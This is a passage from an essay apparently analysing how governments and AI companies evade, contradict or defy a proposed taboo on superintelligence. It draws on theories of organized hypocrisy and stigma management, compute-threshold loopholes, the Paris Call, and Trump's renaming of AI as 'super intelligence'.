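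But the calculation counts only the risk removed by broadening the taboo. Shunning software that reads X-rays would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence, so it would not be justified if it caused even a few deaths. Coding assistants are a harder case. They are among the most useful AI systems, but they also speed up AI research, so a taboo that exempted them might be too narrow to work. Campaigners would need to argue about such systems one at a time, which people with an absolute objection are unlikely to do.

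It is also harder to notice that a stigma is too broad than that it is too narrow. People may discover that it is too narrow when nobody can switch off a dangerous system. When it is too broad, some people die who would have lived if someone had developed a drug or kept a reactor open, and neither they nor their families ever know it. Economists needed years of data to detect such deaths after reactors closed in Germany and Japan. An overly broad stigma could therefore last for decades without much protest, even if it never became the permanent ban that Bostrom fears.

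## How states evade, contradict or defy a norm they are pressed to accept

A government or company facing a stigma can stop its work or hide it. It can also give the work a respectable name, endorse the norm but continue the work, or reject the norm and attack its defenders. Governments and AI companies were already doing the last three in 2025 and 2026, before any taboo on superintelligence existed.

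### Personal, humanist and powerful

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals. That November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has preferred the term "powerful AI" since 2024 because he thought "artificial general intelligence" carried too much baggage from science fiction. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

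"Personal" describes who would use the system but doesn't limit what it could do. Suleyman's label is more specific, because he said he would rather build systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, than one with unlimited abilities and a lot of independence. If Microsoft kept to that, many campaigners would have little to object to, but outsiders could not tell from the name whether it had.

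Stigma probably had little to do with most of these choices. Amodei and Zuckerberg chose their terms before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025. Suleyman announced his about two weeks after it and wrote at length about the danger of losing control, so his is the most likely of the three to be a response to critics. Companies also want names that set them apart from competitors. A taboo would give them a stronger reason to choose soothing names, as the taboo on torture did for the American officials who used the term "enhanced interrogation".

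Microsoft and OpenAI know how much a definition can matter. For years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed to measure this partly by whether OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had succeeded. A government would lack that check if it let developers decide for themselves whether they had built a superintelligence.

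### Just under the limit

A precise legal definition is easier to enforce than a vague one, but companies can also see exactly what to avoid. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met that description, so within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was nearly identical but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. American officials closed the loophole a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of such chips, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of a similar model, the H800, to train the system that made it famous.

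Developers could get around a limit on training in the same way. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. A company could train four specialist models on 9 × 10^24 operations each and add a program that sends each question to the right one. The training would total 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but no single model would reach the limit. A court might treat the four as one system, but the company could contest that for years. The company could also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, keeping the smaller model's own training below the limit. California's law on frontier models covers a related trick, splitting the training into stages, by counting later rounds of training towards a model's total.

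A developer could also simply wait for better algorithms. If they keep cutting the computing power a system needs by two-thirds a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a system that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 3^t after t years. That drops below 10^25 when

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

After just over two years, a developer could build the same system legally, without any trick. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's recent models suggest that limits set at 10^26 are already too high.

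Definitions based on ability have a different weakness. The Statement on Superintelligence describes AI that could outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a developer could avoid the definition by leaving its system bad at a few of them or by not testing it. Legislators can prevent this with a broader definition, as Sanders and Casar tried to do with their list of precursors, but then they risk banning harmless products.

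Japan hunted whales under the label of research for about thirty years. An international ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s but allowed countries to kill whales for research. Japan issued research permits and sold the meat. In 2005 it began a programme under which it planned to kill about 850 Antarctic minke whales a year. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme's permits were not for scientific research. Japan replaced the programme with a smaller one, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Once it openly defied the ban, it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where the research exemption had been its only legal cover while it pretended to obey.

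### Krasner and Brunsson on hypocrisy

Organized hypocrisy is a stable gap between the norms that states or organisations endorse and what they do. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner used the phrase in *Sovereignty*, his 1999 book about the rule that countries should not interfere in one another's internal affairs. For centuries, governments have endorsed that rule and strong ones have broken it. After the First World War, for example, the victors made Poland and several other states sign treaties protecting their minorities, but Britain and France accepted no such obligations themselves.

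Krasner argued that rulers mainly want to stay in power. International norms often conflict, nobody has the authority to decide which one applies, and strong states can ignore the objections of weak ones. Rulers therefore usually do what they expect to serve their interests, even when it breaks a norm. They keep endorsing the norms they break because those norms are useful to them on other occasions, so a norm can survive repeated violations.

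The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson gave a different explanation in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). An organisation depends on groups that want incompatible things. It can satisfy one with what its leaders say, another with what they formally decide, and a third with what its staff do. Nobody has to be lying, because different people in the organisation may sincerely believe in what it says, decides or does. Brunsson later added that talk can replace action. When a leader promises a measure, the people who want it may stop pressing for it, which makes it less likely to happen.

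On Krasner's account, the gap between what states say about superintelligence and what they do should be widest in the states strong enough to build it. Brunsson's account suggests it should be widest where leaders need the support of both frightened voters and eager investors. In those states, a strong declaration against superintelligence might be a sign that action will not follow.

### Washington, Beijing and London

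Britain fits Brunsson's account fairly well. In January 2025 it adopted a plan to increase publicly owned AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. The next month it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By late 2026 it was supporting international rules. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take AI norms to the G20 in 2027. More than 70 members of parliament had asked for this in September, along with a ban on superintelligence, which the government still opposes. This is more a divided policy than a broken promise, because Britain has never agreed that nobody should build superintelligence.

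China's leaders talk about control more consistently than American ones do. In July 2025 China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation to carry it out. A month later its government set a target of more than 70% take-up of AI agents and devices by 2027. Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But China backed neither the Finnish and Norwegian appeal nor the Paris Call of November, both of which called for outside testing of the most capable models. Its government endorses control in general but keeps that control for itself. It can also leave talk of superintelligence to companies such as Alibaba.

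The United States also says one thing and does another, but its talk is more reckless than its conduct. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, yet at the September summit he agreed to regular talks with China on AI's risks and benefits. He also agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on before Xi arrived. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but neither government explained which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders set no limits on development. The American trade representative reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Even so, analysts told CBS News that the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating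 (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and an incident channel, but Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, quickly ruled out anything stronger. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Yet in November it joined eight other governments in a pact to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Mearsheimer would expect a strong state to choose among agreements in this way.

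### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on AI safety, with about 50 participants joining by video, and published a declaration called the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, which included six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists also included companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the Japanese company Sakana AI was only on the first.

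The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China lead in AI, and Meta had promised everyone a personal superintelligence. Microsoft could sign without contradicting itself because it wants to build a humanist superintelligence.

The declaration never mentions superintelligence. It calls for advanced AI that is safe, useful and "widely available to all", and sets no limit on capability. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways of shutting models down. A company could keep all these promises and still build a superintelligence. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

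Some of the promises go further than that complaint suggests. The shutdown mechanisms have to work during training and internal use, so they cover models that the public never sees. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Dutch version also lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version does not mention it. Without verification, governments would have to trust companies' own accounts of whether they were meeting the other commitments.

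### What a hypocrite gives away

Defenders of norms answer the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that a government that pretends to obey a rule has admitted that the rule is good. Its critics no longer have to argue about the principle and can concentrate on whether the government has kept to it. Australia could win its whaling case against Japan because Japan claimed to be whaling for science, and the judges could compare that claim with how it conducted the whaling.

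The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union wanted Western governments to accept the borders of Eastern Europe, and in return it endorsed a list of human rights that it did not intend to respect. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record the violations, and a similar movement, Charter 77, followed in Czechoslovakia. Both groups could say they were only asking their governments to keep their word. Western diplomats brought up the groups' reports at later conferences.

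The example also shows how slowly this can work. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and by 1982 so many members of the Moscow group were in prison or exile that the remaining members disbanded it. Historians still disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to the collapse of communism in 1989. Campaigners who believe superintelligence is only a few years away cannot rely on a method that took more than a decade to have any effect.

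Critics can also accuse a government of hypocrisy only over what it has conceded. They can use the Paris Call to ask whether OpenAI can shut down an unreleased model, or whether Anthropic's outside testers are independent. It doesn't help them argue that neither company should be building such models at all, because nobody has conceded that. This is the main reason the charge of hypocrisy is weaker for superintelligence than it was for torture. If Brunsson is right, the Paris Call could even make a ban less likely by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded one.

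### Germany, Austria and Cuba

Some governments pretend to accept the norm, but others decide they would gain more by openly rejecting it. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) examines how states cope when others treat them as deviant. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how individuals live with a stigma, and its three main cases are Germany, Austria and Cuba.

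| Response to stigma | Case | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Germany after the Second World War | A developer gives up superintelligence and helps to enforce the ban |
| Reject it | Austria in 2000 | A developer says its system is under control, so the norm does not apply |
| Reverse it | Cuba and the United States | A government boasts about building superintelligence and calls its critics the real danger |

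Germany accepted that it had committed terrible crimes and eventually gained respect for facing them openly. When the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government in February 2000, the other 14 members of the European Union cut back their diplomatic contacts with the country. Austrian leaders said that they shared Europe's values and had done nothing to deserve this, and the 14 dropped these measures in September. Cuba turned American condemnation into a source of pride and accused the United States of being the real offender. It has had some success, as the UN General Assembly has voted against the American embargo almost every year since 1992.

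Adler-Nissen concludes that stigmatised states are not passive and can sometimes change the dominant moral view, so a norm may not spread simply because most governments support it. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West, distinguishes another response, evasion, which best describes what the AI companies do with their labels.

Stigma also works only if the target cares what its critics think. Austria depended on the other members of the European Union in a way that Cuba did not depend on the United States. A country that expected superintelligence to free it from depending on anyone would have little reason to care about disapproval.

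### When criticism from abroad backfires

Foreign criticism can strengthen the policy it attacks. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that shame is a powerful motive but often works against human rights campaigns, especially when cultural outsiders seem to condemn local ways of life. People who feel outsiders have insulted their country may rally behind a leader they would otherwise criticise.

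In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of shaming depends on who does it. Governments readily condemn their rivals because they have little to lose, but the leaders they condemn can easily dismiss the criticism as hostile. Criticism from friends is rarer, but governments take it more seriously. Terman and Erik Voeten had earlier studied the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights record and found that governments were more likely to accept a recommendation from a strategic partner than a similar one from another state.

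By this reasoning, Chinese criticism of an American superintelligence project would fail or backfire, while criticism from Canada or Norway might help. But a leader can also present friends as opponents. Trump does this when he calls a proposal mainly from European allies a globalist scheme.

Other experiments have found that shaming can work. When researchers told Americans that foreign countries were criticising the United States over the Paris climate agreement, support for complying rose. The criticism was effective when the government had taken some steps but fallen short, and made little difference when it had not tried to comply or had complied in full. If people react the same way to criticism over AI, campaigners should have more success shaming Britain or the companies that signed the Paris Call than shaming a White House that has promised nothing.

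Foreign shaming can increase public support for a norm and still provoke a leader to defy it. Suppose it turns eight voters in every hundred against an AI project and makes five keener on it. Public opinion as a whole has moved towards the critics, but the leader gains by defying them if the eight already voted for the opposition and the five help to choose candidates in the leader's own party.

### From artificial to super

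On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "the much more accurate term 'super'", and that he hoped the rest of the world would follow, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

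The speech looks like Cuba's strategy. Trump used campaigners' word for what they fear most as a compliment. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, and presented those who want to control the technology as the real threat. Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures shortly before he spoke.

But most of the policy predated the pressure. In February 2025, eight months before the Statement on Superintelligence, Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Trump also renames things that carry no stigma. His administration had already changed the Gulf of Mexico to the Gulf of America and Lake Ontario to Lake America. According to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026), he had backed the new name for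 AI with polls on social media. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes the name as borrowed from the AI laboratories, which suggests he was copying the industry's boast more than answering its critics.

The United States would very probably have refused international control without any campaign against superintelligence. The campaign and the foreign appeals gave Trump opponents to name and may have affected how he expressed the refusal. No taboo existed, so he was defying a demand for oversight. A realist would say that his critics' disapproval did him no harm, so we can learn little from his speech about how he would behave if it did.

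Trump's next steps were not purely defiant either. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

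If Trump had fully reversed the stigma, he would have no reason to mention guardrails. His softer words came around the time of the midterm elections, so he may have been responding to American voters more than to foreign governments. They did not commit him to anything, and he might drop them as easily as he adopted them. But he has now admitted that some AI is dangerous, and his critics can quote him.

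### A ban on something the government praises

The new name makes a ban on superintelligence harder to explain. In American government documents, superintelligence now means any AI, including a chatbot that helps with homework. A voter who hears that Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think he wants to ban all AI. Officials could reject the ban as absurd without discussing uncontrollable systems. Unless pollsters define the word in their questions, they will also have trouble comparing new answers with the 64% figure from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll.

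A taboo also depends partly on people being embarrassed to admit what they do. An engineer who says she works on superintelligence could now be describing an ordinary government job. Someone who thinks the work is wrong can still refuse it, but can no longer assume that the word "superintelligence" alone will make other people uneasy.

The change has not spread far. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said Xi had also agreed to use the new term. But Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives China's version of the results, refers throughout to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The two governments publicly used different names for the technology they had just agreed to discuss regularly.

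People can also praise a technology while a taboo forms against one use of it. In the 1950s "atomic" was a glamorous word, and Las Vegas bars served atomic cocktails to tourists who came to watch mushroom clouds from the Nevada test site. The taboo on nuclear weapons could still grow because it concerned a particular act, not the word. Campaigners could likewise condemn specific acts, such as recursive self-improvement, which Aguirre and Casar already single out, or building a system that nobody can switch off.

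Trump's change of name could hurt the industry he wants to promote if campaigners keep using the old word and make it frightening. Unlike the doctors who dropped "nuclear" from the name of a scanner, the American government has given software that reads X-rays the same name as the system that campaigners say could kill everyone.
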